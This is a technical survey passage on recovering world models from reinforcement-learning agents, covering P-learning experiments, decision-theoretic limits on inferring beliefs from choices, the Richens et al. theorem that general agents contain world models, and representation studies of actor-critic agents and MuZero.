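The first experiments used FourRooms, an 11 × 11 grid with 68 open cells, divided by walls into four rooms. The researchers used PQN, a form of deep Q-learning, to train agents on different numbers of goals, then extracted a transition function from the Q-values. Because the environment is small, they could solve the equations directly instead of correcting a guess step by step. Solving them for all 272 combinations of cell and action took less than a second.

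They then used the extracted model to plan policies for tasks the agent had never seen. Each task had a target cell and one or more unsafe cells that ended the episode without reward. The planner needed only the extracted transition function and the new reward function, with no further experience of the environment. The table compares the number of goals in each of three versions of FourRooms with the number the theorems require.

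| Version | Effect of an action | Training goals | Goals needed for a guarantee | Return on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves one cell in the chosen direction | 1 | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time, and 90° to either side a quarter of the time each | 4 | 4, if the possible next cells are known | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Deterministic, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | 68 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

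The first two results depended on some help. In the deterministic version, the researchers added random numbers to the rewards to prevent ties. In the windy version, they told the extraction procedure that a move could only lead to a neighbouring cell or stay in place, which reduced the unknowns for each action from 68 to 5. This is a reasonable assumption about a grid, but it didn't come from the agent.

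The gap between 20 and 68 in the teleporting result is less surprising than it looks, because only four cells behave randomly and each leads to 16 possible cells. For almost all rewards, someone who knew which 16 would need just 15 goals, and someone who didn't would need 31. One of the two test tasks also made all four teleporting cells unsafe and ended the episode when the agent entered one, so that task could not test whether the extracted model had the right probabilities for where those cells lead.

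Planning with a model extracted from too few goals can be dangerous. In an early draft of the paper, Letcher and colleagues describe a similar grid with one forbidden cell. With 40 goals, the plan took the shortest route that avoided the cell. With 35 goals the plan was suboptimal, and with 30 it was dangerous. The problem may not show up in the agent's performance on its own goals, because its Q-values can be correct for those goals and still leave other transitions ambiguous.

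### Reacher and MountainCar

Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm whose state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The researchers trained agents to bring the fingertip within 0.2 of one of four points, each at a distance of 1 from the base. The learned Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them predicted the next state with a corresponding error of only 0.00012. Extracting the model took less than ten seconds, while training the agent took up to five minutes.

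These inaccurate values still yield an accurate model because P-learning compares the value of an action with the values of the states it might lead to, and an error that affects both alike mostly cancels. If every value for a goal is too high by 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, as it was here, the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by only 0.001. Q-learning also trains the network to make the two sides agree, so its values can be consistent from one step to the next even when they are far from correct.

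The theorem for this setting requires infinitely many goals, yet four were enough in practice, plausibly because each goal supplies one equation for the next state's four unknown coordinates. The values for fingertip positions also depend on the joint velocities, because a moving arm reaches some positions sooner than others. Four equations can have several solutions, but the extraction network initially predicts that the state won't change, which favours solutions close to the current state. Adamczyk had proposed using the same kind of prior knowledge to choose between states with equal values.

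The Q-network for Reacher may have trained on many more goals than the four fingertip positions for which P-learning read out its values. The researchers used hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating another goal as the intended one. In the usual form of the setting they report for Reacher, the substitute goals are positions that the arm reached later in the same episode, but they may have applied it differently.

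The researchers then planned policies inside the extracted model for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the base as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint velocities. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulator. The velocity result is the most striking, because every training goal concerned position. Successor features based on the position goals could not have solved the angle or velocity task, since the values for those tasks are not weighted sums of the values the agent had learned. These tests are also better evidence of the model's accuracy than its one-step prediction error. An arm moves little in one step, so even a crude model can have a small error, but planning requires the model to be right about what each action changes.

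In MountainCar, a simpler task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley before it can climb out. The agents trained on four target positions, and the extracted model had a normalised error of 0.0067. The model again supported planning for new kinds of goals, including reaching a high speed, going to the nearer of two targets, and climbing to the top without exceeding a speed of 0.05, although the fastest route requires at least 0.06.

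In Reacher, the researchers also compared networks of 42 sizes, training each ten times. Agents that earned higher returns on their training goals almost always had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. They also yielded better policies for the unseen goals, with a correlation of 0.95. Larger networks can estimate every Q-value more accurately, which would improve both the agent's choices and the model that P-learning calculates from those values, so the comparison does not show that a better world model caused the better performance.

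### Two agents with the same error

Letcher and colleagues trained a second MountainCar agent to reach four target velocities instead of positions. The model extracted from this agent was nearly identical to the first agent's. The normalised error between the two models was 0.00017, while the error between the models and the real dynamics was 0.0072, about 42 times as large. They informally hypothesise from this agreement that agents trained on a few goals about one variable tend to learn accurate dynamics for all the variables that affect it.

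The agreement shows that the extracted model depends very little on whether the goals concern position or velocity, as it should if the method separates knowledge from goals. But if the two models are much closer to each other than to the truth, their errors must be largely the same. Independent errors would have made the models differ more, so the shared error has a common source, which the experiment does not identify.

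The errors may come from the agents' training. Both agents used the same network design and started each episode near the bottom of the valley, so both may have had little practice in the same remote states. The extraction procedure may also have introduced errors that the agents themselves don't have. It used the same small network for both agents, started from the same assumption that nothing changes, and may have smoothed over abrupt events such as the car hitting the edge of the track.

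Two experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could run P-learning on exact Q-values calculated from the real dynamics, so that any remaining error would have to come from the extraction. They could also train the extraction network directly on real transitions to see how accurately it can represent them. Until these experiments are done, agreement between agents is good evidence that the method is consistent but weak evidence that it recovers the true dynamics.

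### What the reader has to supply

P-learning can separate the environment's dynamics from the agent's goals only if the researcher already knows those goals. If the researcher thought that the reward for arriving in x was 2 instead of 1, the second equation in the four-state example would become 2P(x) = 0.7, and the method would return 0.35 and 0.65 with no sign of an error. The method therefore doesn't work for agents whose rewards are unknown or misdescribed, which may be the ones researchers most want to inspect.

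Whoever applies P-learning also supplies the set of states. The method can find that action a leads to x with probability 0.7 because x is already among the candidate states. In Reacher, the researchers chose joint angles and velocities to describe the arm. P-learning recovers the rules in terms of a description that people have chosen, and would not discover new concepts.

With at least as many goals as states, almost any table of Q-values has a single best-fitting transition function, even a table of random numbers, so finding a unique answer is not by itself evidence that the agent knows the environment's rules. Researchers can therefore extract a model from an agent that has not finished learning, but the model may not resemble the environment. In the experiments, researchers could check each model against a simulator. Without a simulator, they could extract a model from some of the goals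 and test whether it predicts the agent's Q-values for the others.

Successful extraction does not show that the agent uses a world model. A Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value and need not predict the next state to do so. A researcher can recover the transition probabilities by solving the Bellman equation for many goals at once. Determining whether the network represents possible next states, and whether its choices depend on those representations, requires examining its internal activations.

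The method also doesn't yet apply to many agents. It requires Q-values and an agent that observes the complete state, and the researchers have not tested it on very large finite environments. The Crafter agent that Naderi and colleagues studied meets neither requirement. If the environment is available and a researcher only wants a model of it, training one directly is more efficient, as Letcher and colleagues acknowledged in their early draft. P-learning is more useful for finding out what an existing agent has learned, or for giving it a new goal or safety constraint without retraining.

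Much of the method's power comes from having the numerical values and not just the agent's decisions. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that knowing the best actions for every reward on states and actions can still leave many transition functions possible. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that choices can reveal more when the goals involve several steps. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends that result to agents that act randomly and see only part of their environment.

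## What an agent's choices reveal about its knowledge

P-learning starts from the numerical values an agent gives its actions, but an observer often has only the agent's choices. Every choice depends both on what the agent expects to happen and on how much it wants each result, so different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose tomorrow will be wet or dry, and an agent chooses acts by their expected payoff. One agent gives each kind of weather a probability of 1/2 but counts payoffs double when it is wet. Another gives wet weather a probability of 2/3 and counts all payoffs equally. For an act that pays w in wet weather and d in dry weather, the two agents calculate

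1/2 × 2w + 1/2 × d = w + d/2

2/3 × w + 1/3 × d = 2/3 × (w + d/2)

The second result is always two thirds of the first, so the two agents rank every act in the same order. The ranking also stays the same if we multiply each state's probability by any positive number, divide the payoffs in that state by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. An observer who sees only the ranking can therefore attribute any probabilities to the agent, as long as the same states have probability zero.

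Financial traders use this freedom. The online essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* notes that traders often price products as if losses were more likely than they really are, because this makes the mathematics easier. The essay also points out that a change in someone's behaviour doesn't by itself show whether the person has new values or new information.

### Savage's theorem

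Decision theorists have nevertheless tried to derive beliefs from preferences. The best-known result is Leonard Savage's, from 1954, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out in detail. Savage separates states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent has preferences over all possible acts. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent ranks acts by

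EU(f) = Σ_s Pr(s) u(f(s)),

where Pr(s) is the agent's probability for state s, f(s) is the outcome of act f in that state, and u is the utility of the outcome. The theorem gives exactly one probability function. The utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

If someone would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. Several axioms support this inference. One requires that the agent prefer to bet on the same event whatever the size of the prize. Another, State Neutrality, requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whichever state occurs.

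However, State Neutrality is too weak to remove the confound. Doubling every payoff in wet weather doesn't change their order, so the first agent in the weather example can satisfy all the axioms (once we divide the two states finely enough). Savage's theorem then assigns the agent a probability of 2/3 for wet weather, although the agent believes the probability is 1/2. The problem of state-dependent utility is that the probabilities are unique only if we also assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state, and the agent's preferences can't confirm that assumption.

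One response is to describe outcomes more fully. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome should be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including an impossible act that delivers "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Adding more detail to the outcomes creates more of these impossible acts.

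Even if only one set of beliefs and desires fits an agent's choices, the agent may not actually have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports the objection that an agent's preferences might satisfy the axioms but have little connection with its actual beliefs and desires.

### Trading probability against desirability

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the impossible acts. It treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and the agent has both a probability and a desirability for each. If p can come true in several mutually exclusive ways p_1, p_2 and so on, its desirability is

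Des(p) = Σ_i Des(p_i) Pr(p_i | p).

Ethan Bolker proved that preferences meeting certain conditions always have a representation of this kind, but usually not a unique one. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that the desirabilities are fixed only up to what mathematicians call fractional linear transformations. If we set the desirability of a certain truth to zero, one family of these is

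Pr*(p) = Pr(p) (1 + c Des(p)) and Des*(p) = Des(p) / (1 + c Des(p)),

for any number c that keeps 1 + c Des(p) positive for every proposition. The new desirabilities have the same order as the old ones, and the new probabilities still add up correctly.

For example, suppose an agent gives a sunny weekend a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1.5, and a rainy one a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −1. With c = 0.5, sun has a probability of 0.7 and a desirability of about 0.86, while rain has a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of −2. Both descriptions fit the same preferences, but rain is more likely in the first and sun is more likely in the second. Preferences determine the probabilities uniquely only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then no c other than zero keeps all the probabilities positive.

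The ambiguity can also be shown geometrically. Each proposition is drawn as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose vertical length is its probability times its desirability, so the arrow's slope is the desirability. Rotating all the arrows by the same small angle changes the probabilities and desirabilities but keeps the propositions in the same order of desirability. In the online discussion of *probability is real and value is complex*, one contributor considers this ambiguity realistic, since people can often describe a situation in terms of either probability or preference.

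Economists have mostly disliked it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many accept claims about beliefs only where preferences can establish them. The philosopher James Joyce replies that reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be expected to settle what a person believes. He proposes adding conditions on the agent's judgments about which events are more likely. The combined conditions single out one set of beliefs, but an observer would need evidence of those judgments besides the agent's preferences.

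### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Savage and Jeffrey both assume a rational agent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption but gives the observer complete knowledge of the environment and the agent's policy. It describes an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's reasoning, including its biases and false beliefs. The observer's task is to find the pair (p, R) that produced the policy.

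Behaviour does not restrict the reward function R, because for any R there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy. An agent that takes action a in the four-state environment might want to reach x and know that a usually leads there, or it might want to reach y and have the two actions confused. The observer also cannot choose a policy that does reasonably well under every candidate reward, because for any policy there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

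Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this favours wrong answers. A short addition to the program for the simplest pair that fits the policy is enough to compute the policy, and another short addition builds a degenerate pair from that policy. One such pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Another rewards the agent for doing whatever it does, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Both are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the policy. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of its input also adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent's goals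 from their opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give any favoured pair a very short program.

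People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. An observer of an artificial agent also needs some assumption. One option is to give the agent a goal and assume that the agent is good at achieving it.

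### What a known goal adds

Suppose an agent in the four-state environment has the goal of being in x at the next step, and it chooses a over b. If the agent is competent, a must be at least as likely as b to lead to x. The true probabilities are 0.7 for a and 0.1 for b, but the agent would make the same choice if they were 0.51 and 0.5. Its choice therefore gives only the ordering of the two probabilities, whereas its numerical value for the same goal would be 0.7, the probability for a.

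Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove in *General agents contain world models* that goals of this kind are never enough to bound any single transition probability. Their Theorem 2 concerns myopic agents, whose goals all depend on what happens immediately after the first action, and it holds even if the agent chooses perfectly for every possible set of target states. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal in that world, so the agent's behaviour is consistent with it whatever the shared probabilities are. The choices still rule out some combinations of probabilities, such as those that make b the better route to x.

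Longer goals let us turn orderings into numbers. The method applies to environments with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The four-state environment meets the last condition if G leads back to s instead of ending the episode. The agent observes the complete state and acts deterministically, though it may remember its history.

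A goal in this framework is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Each sub-goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, next or eventually. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A maintenance robot might have the goal of either carrying out a repair step by step or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. Its first move shows which option it considers more likely to succeed.

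### Finding where the choice switches

To estimate the probability that action a leads from state s to state x, Richens and colleagues offer the agent two ways to succeed. It can open with a, then try a in s N times and land in x at most k times. Or it can open with b, then make the same N attempts and land in x more than k times. The opening action only signals which option the agent has chosen. Since the agent can always get back to s, its chance of success depends only on k, N and the unknown probability.

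If k is small, landing in x more than k times is the better bet. As k rises, the other option improves, and a competent agent eventually switches to it. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which always differs from N times the true probability by at most one.

The table below gives the chances for a true probability of 0.7 and ten attempts. The last column is for an agent whose success rate can be as low as half the best possible rate.

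| k | Chance of landing in x at most k times | Chance of landing in x more than k times | Optimal agent opens with | Less competent agent may open with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b | b |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | b | a or b |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a | a or b |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a | a |

The estimate is (k* − 1/2) / N, where N is the number of attempts and k* is the smallest k for which the agent opens with *a*. For the optimal agent this is 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts it would be 0.695. The less competent agent may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

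The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal, so the agent never has to make the attempts. The goals also contain information that ordinary rewards may lack. Success depends on a count of past events rather than the current state and action, so Batra's result about optimal actions doesn't apply here.

### The error bound

Theorem 1 of *General agents contain world models* turns this procedure into a guarantee. Let P be the true probability of a particular transition and P̂ the estimate. Let n be the greatest goal depth at which the agent is competent, which must be more than 1. Let δ be its failure rate, meaning that for every goal up to that depth its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Then

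|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and a depth of 51 (25 attempts), the error bound is 0.1. If δ is 0.75, so that the agent may succeed only a quarter as often as an optimal one, the bound rises to 0.2. Increasing the depth to 201 brings it back to 0.1. For any δ below 1, a large enough depth makes the error as small as we like.

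The actual error is often smaller than the bound. With 25 attempts and an optimal agent, the switch comes within one success of the true average, so the error is at most 1/25, or 0.04. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate accurately. For P = 0.01, with depth 51 and a perfect agent, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore do well on all these goals without knowing whether the event is possible at all. That is what a safety researcher would want to know about a disastrous event, such as a robot arm breaking.

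The theorem assumes competence on all goals up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals for each transition. Even these are elaborate, since with 25 attempts the two options together cover more than 33 million patterns of success and failure. Richens and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm with simpler goals and weaker guarantees. It first tests whether the agent treats success or failure as more likely on a single attempt. If success is more likely, it has the agent choose between a run of n successes and a run of k failures, and finds the k at which the agent's choice changes. For a probability of 0.7 and ten successes, the change comes at three failures, because 0.7¹⁰ is slightly more than 0.3³. The resulting estimate is about 0.72.

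### An experiment with 20 states

The researchers tested the simpler algorithm in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience.

| Steps of experience | Mean error at depth 10 | Mean error at depth 50 | Mean error at depth 600 |
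|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some of the goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of the agents. The algorithm still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that did well on average. This is encouraging, because real agents are unlikely to be competent at every goal.

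However, these agents were model-based. The extraction algorithm had no access to their estimates of the transition probabilities, so the experiment is a fair test of whether the algorithm can recover a model from choices, but it doesn't test the more surprising implication of Theorem 1, that agents trained without an explicit model also contain a model.

The errors also level off after a depth of about 50. Deeper goals measure the agent's estimates more finely but can't correct them. Most of the remaining error is probably in the estimates themselves, which would explain why it shrinks with more experience but not with more depth.

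### True dynamics or the agent's beliefs

Theorem 1 recovers the environment's real transition probabilities, not the agent's beliefs about them. Savage's theorem assumes only that an agent's preferences are consistent, so it can assign beliefs to an agent that has learned nothing. Richens and colleagues give the example of a policy that acts completely at random, which may still match some world model and utility function. They instead assume that the agent succeeds at the goals in Theorem 1, which it can't do reliably unless its choices fit the real environment.

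Studying an agent's mistakes requires a different assumption, that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model. The same algorithm then returns that model, with the same error bound. This assumption is much weaker than Savage's requirements, since the agent may plan imperfectly and need not rank every act. But it is harder to check, because an observer can measure an agent's success in a simulator but needs some independent access to its world model to test whether its choices fit that model.

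Both versions assume that the agent is pursuing the goal the observer gave it. If the agent has a private aversion to opening with b, it will switch too early, and the algorithm's probability estimate will be too low. Under the success assumption, an observer could in principle detect the aversion as a drop in performance, but under the consistency assumption, the observer could mistake it for a false belief, the same confound as in the weather example.

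### Agents that are competent only in places

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent stays uniformly competent as goals get deeper. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and its choices depend only on the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some deep enough goal on which the agent exceeds that rate. For example, if an agent's chance of completing a step is 95% of the best achievable chance, its chance of completing that step 14 times in a row is less than half the best achievable. Theorem 1 guarantees any desired accuracy at great enough depth, but an imperfect agent of this kind can't keep the same failure rate as the depth grows.

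Their alternative is to examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition's probability, and ask the agent to choose between landing in x exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times in n attempts. An optimal agent prefers r + 1 when the probability is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so its switching point places the probability between two neighbouring fractions. For a probability of 0.7 and ten attempts, these are 7/11 and 8/11, and the estimate is their midpoint, 0.68. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

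1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0, the new bound is 0.02, compared with 0.1 from Theorem 1. In their experiments at n = 100, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67%, against 5.31% for the earlier theorem. Part of that gap arises because the two papers count differently, and 100 attempts amount to a depth of 201 in the earlier paper, where the bound would be about 3.7%. The second term of the new bound doesn't shrink with more attempts, so for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the older bound is tighter from 22 attempts onwards. The new method is better for agents that are nearly perfect on a transition but can't handle very deep goals.

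A more serious limitation is that certifying a transition requires its true probability, or a very good estimate from a simulator or logged data. The agent's choices imply an interval for the probability, and the algorithm certifies the transition if the true value lies inside. The algorithm's own estimate comes from much the same interval, so certified estimates are bound to be fairly accurate. The smaller errors for certified transitions than for uncertified ones in the experiments are therefore unsurprising. People can use the method to audit what an agent knows about an environment they already understand, but not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

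Lu and colleagues also prove that some outside check is necessary. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour looks competent. For example, if an agent trying to reach x always takes b, an observer who assumes the agent is competent will conclude that b is the better route, and the agent's choices will not contradict this.

In practice, certification shows where an agent's plans can be trusted. In a maze with 625 states, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably collected the key and opened the door, taking a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. This is a single demonstration, again with an agent that planned in an explicit model, but it fits the idea that an agent can be dependable in one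 part of its environment and useless in another.

### Encoded in the policy

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. They contrast it with Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can respond intelligently to what it senses without representing the world internally. The either-or goals test this idea well because the agent has to commit itself before making any attempts, so it can't look at the world to see how often a will lead to x. But the result applies only to agents that can handle such goals, and Brooks's approach may still work for those that can't or don't need to.

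Even for a capable agent, the theorem shows only that the policy encodes the transition probabilities. As with P-learning, this doesn't mean the agent uses them. A huge table that listed the correct opening action for every goal would satisfy the assumptions, and one could extract the probabilities from it. A neural network is too small to store such a table for a large environment, so it probably relies on something more compact, but we can't tell from the theorem what that is.

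Transition probabilities also leave out some facts about an environment. If temperature and pressure change together in a single step, the probabilities show how they vary together but generally not which one affects the other. An agent can pursue new goals in the same environment without knowing this. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt found that an agent does need causal knowledge to adapt when the environment itself changes.

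An agent may also know more than its choices show. If it has learned the dynamics accurately but plans badly, it will fail many of the goals, and the algorithm may return a poor model or none. A researcher might still find that knowledge in the network's activations.

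## How training to act and to evaluate shapes internal representations

The information a researcher can find in a network's activations depends on the loss, the number that training reduces. The network has to keep information that lowers its loss and can discard the rest. An actor can merge states that call for the same action because its loss depends on the actions it chooses, while a critic can merge states of equal value because its loss depends on how accurately it estimates values.

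In the single-goal maze, for example, the actor needs only the best of four moves, and the critic needs only the distance to the goal. On an open grid, 20 squares are five steps from the goal. Knowing the best move as well would narrow the agent's position to about five of those squares, but neither network would have to store which of the five the agent is on.

These are minimum requirements. Neither loss directly penalises a network for keeping extra information, and trained networks often keep some. We have to measure a trained network to find out what information it has lost, because the theory only covers what it could lose without performing worse.

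### The assembly line again

Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as one that allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct states. In their example of an inspector on an assembly line, the actor needs only two states, "accept" and "reject". The inspector receives a reward for each correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. An optimal inspector makes no mistakes, so the value of its position depends only on how many parts are left, not on whether the current one should be accepted or rejected. The critic's optimal representation therefore encodes only the number of parts left. With a reward of 1 for each correct decision and a discount factor of 0.9, three remaining parts are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, two are worth 1.9 and one is worth 1.

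The count contains some information about dynamics, because a state with two parts left always follows a state with three. The actor's states contain none, because a defect in one part does not help predict a defect in the next. But the count does not show whether the current part is defective, so an agent with only the critic's representation could not do the job. Its best policy would be to reject every part, which keeps the episode going.

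One representation could serve both the actor and the critic by storing the count and the verdict together. With ten parts, the actor needs two states and the critic needs ten, while a shared representation needs 20. In a network of limited size, storing more of one kind of information leaves less room for the other.

### Separating the actor from the critic

To see whether real networks specialise in this way, Garcin and colleagues trained agents with three related actor-critic algorithms, including PPO, which also trained the Crafter agent. The agents played Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. In some agents the actor and critic shared one representation, and in others each had a separate network. After training, the researchers estimated four kinds of mutual information from the states the agents visited. The table gives the changes for PPO agents, relative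 to the shared representation.

| What the representation contains information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return the agent goes on to earn | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

After the changes in the last row, the critic has roughly a hundred times as much information linking consecutive states as the actor has. The other two algorithms showed the same kind of specialisation. Separating the networks also made better use of capacity, since PPO agents with separate networks outperformed agents whose shared network had four times as many parameters.

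The critic is therefore a better place than the actor to start looking for knowledge of dynamics. A PPO agent uses its critic only during training, so developers who want to study the agent later should keep a copy of the critic.

However, the measure in the last row can be high even if a representation contains nothing about how the game changes. A representation that stored only the current level would score well, because consecutive states come from the same level. The critic's information about levels also rose, so part of the 324% may come from facts that stay constant within a level.

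The action measure has a similar problem, because an actor that stores only "accept" or "reject" reveals which action the agent takes but contains nothing about what that action does. The actor's 23% gain is therefore weak evidence that it represents what actions do, and the critic lost nearly half of its information about actions. A full transition function needs both the link between consecutive states and how that link depends on the action. Garcin and colleagues prove that a representation that keeps all the information of both kinds also keeps the Markov property, meaning that its current state is enough to predict its next one. Neither network came close, because separation raised one measure and lowered the other in each.

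### The policy behind the critic's data

The assembly-line example does not explain why the separate actor gained information about returns. The actor in that example does not need to know how many parts remain, and the separate actor's network no longer shared anything with the critic's. But its training still used the critic's value estimates, which indicate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

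Garcin and colleagues found that the critic had changed the agent's behaviour so that its observations contained more information about value. The actor extracted about the same share of this information as before. When the researchers gave the critic an extra objective that made its representation reflect differences in value between states, the agent's observations usually came to contain more information about values and about which observations were consecutive, but performance generally fell.

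The critic's knowledge therefore depends on the policy in two ways. It learns only from states the policy visits, so if the agent never opens a door, the critic gets no data about what is behind it. It also learns the returns of this particular policy, averaged over the policy's later actions. Its information about dynamics is probably closer to Pπ, the transition matrix behind the successor representation, than to P. The critic may therefore have plenty of information about which states follow one another but be unable to predict what a different action would do.

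### MuZero's three functions

Some agents have a separate network for predicting the results of actions, which seems a more promising place to find P. The best-known example is DeepMind's MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). AlphaZero plans with a program that contains the rules of the game, while MuZero plans with a model it learns.

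The agent has three functions. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state, a list of numbers inside the network. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value. If ŝ^k is the latent state after k imagined actions, then

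ŝ^0 = h(observations so far)

(r^k, ŝ^k) = g(ŝ^(k−1), a^k)

(p^k, v^k) = f(ŝ^k).

MuZero chooses a move by using these functions in a tree search. The search simulates many sequences of actions and explores those that look promising more often. MuZero then usually plays the action that the search tried most often as the first step. It never has to convert a latent state back into a board or a screen.

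All three functions learn together. The training program takes a recorded game, starts from one position, and applies g to the next K actions that the agent really took, with K = 5 in the original experiments. It then adds up three losses over those steps:

Σ_k [ ℓ_r(u_k, r^k) + ℓ_v(z_k, v^k) + ℓ_p(π_k, p^k) ]

The first compares the predicted reward with u_k, the reward the agent received. The second compares the predicted value with z_k, which is the final result in board games and an estimate of the return in Atari games. The third compares the predicted policy with π_k, the moves that the tree search favoured at that point in the recorded game. (A further term keeps the weights small.)

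None of these losses requires the model to predict the next observation or ŝ^k to match the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a model that can reconstruct every pixel may use most of its capacity on details irrelevant to planning, whereas MuZero can learn whatever internal rules lead to accurate plans. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a model a "task-relevant misspecification", because it can predict values correctly even when it is wrong about observations.

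A dynamics network therefore does not remove the ambiguity of value equivalence. In the four-state environment with the reward at G, x and y have equal value, so the dynamics function could return the same latent state for a and b and still make perfect predictions.

### Tests on unfamiliar policies

A value-equivalent model should at least give correct values for the policies in a given set. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how large that set is in practice. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) for 100,000 steps, 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) for 1 million steps, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps. All three environments were deterministic, which suits MuZero's deterministic dynamics function.

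For a given state and sequence of actions, the researchers compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted with the total from the real environment. They first tested the policy that had collected the training data, over the number of steps the model was trained to predict (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The errors were close to zero for the first few steps but grew steadily with the horizon. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for this policy, for which they should have been most accurate.

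Next, they tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two actions, so there were 256 sequences from each state. In all three environments, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be, and the pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on.

The researchers also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits their use for finding better policies, because they may not rate those policies as better.

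The planning tests support this interpretation. He et al. removed MuZero's value estimates from the search, so the search had to rely on the dynamics function, and compared the learned model with the real environment. They also ran the search with and without the learned policy as a guide.

| Environment | Learned model, no guidance from the policy | Learned model, guided by the policy |
|---|---|---|
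| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far less well than the real environment | Somewhat better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Somewhat better than the policy alone |
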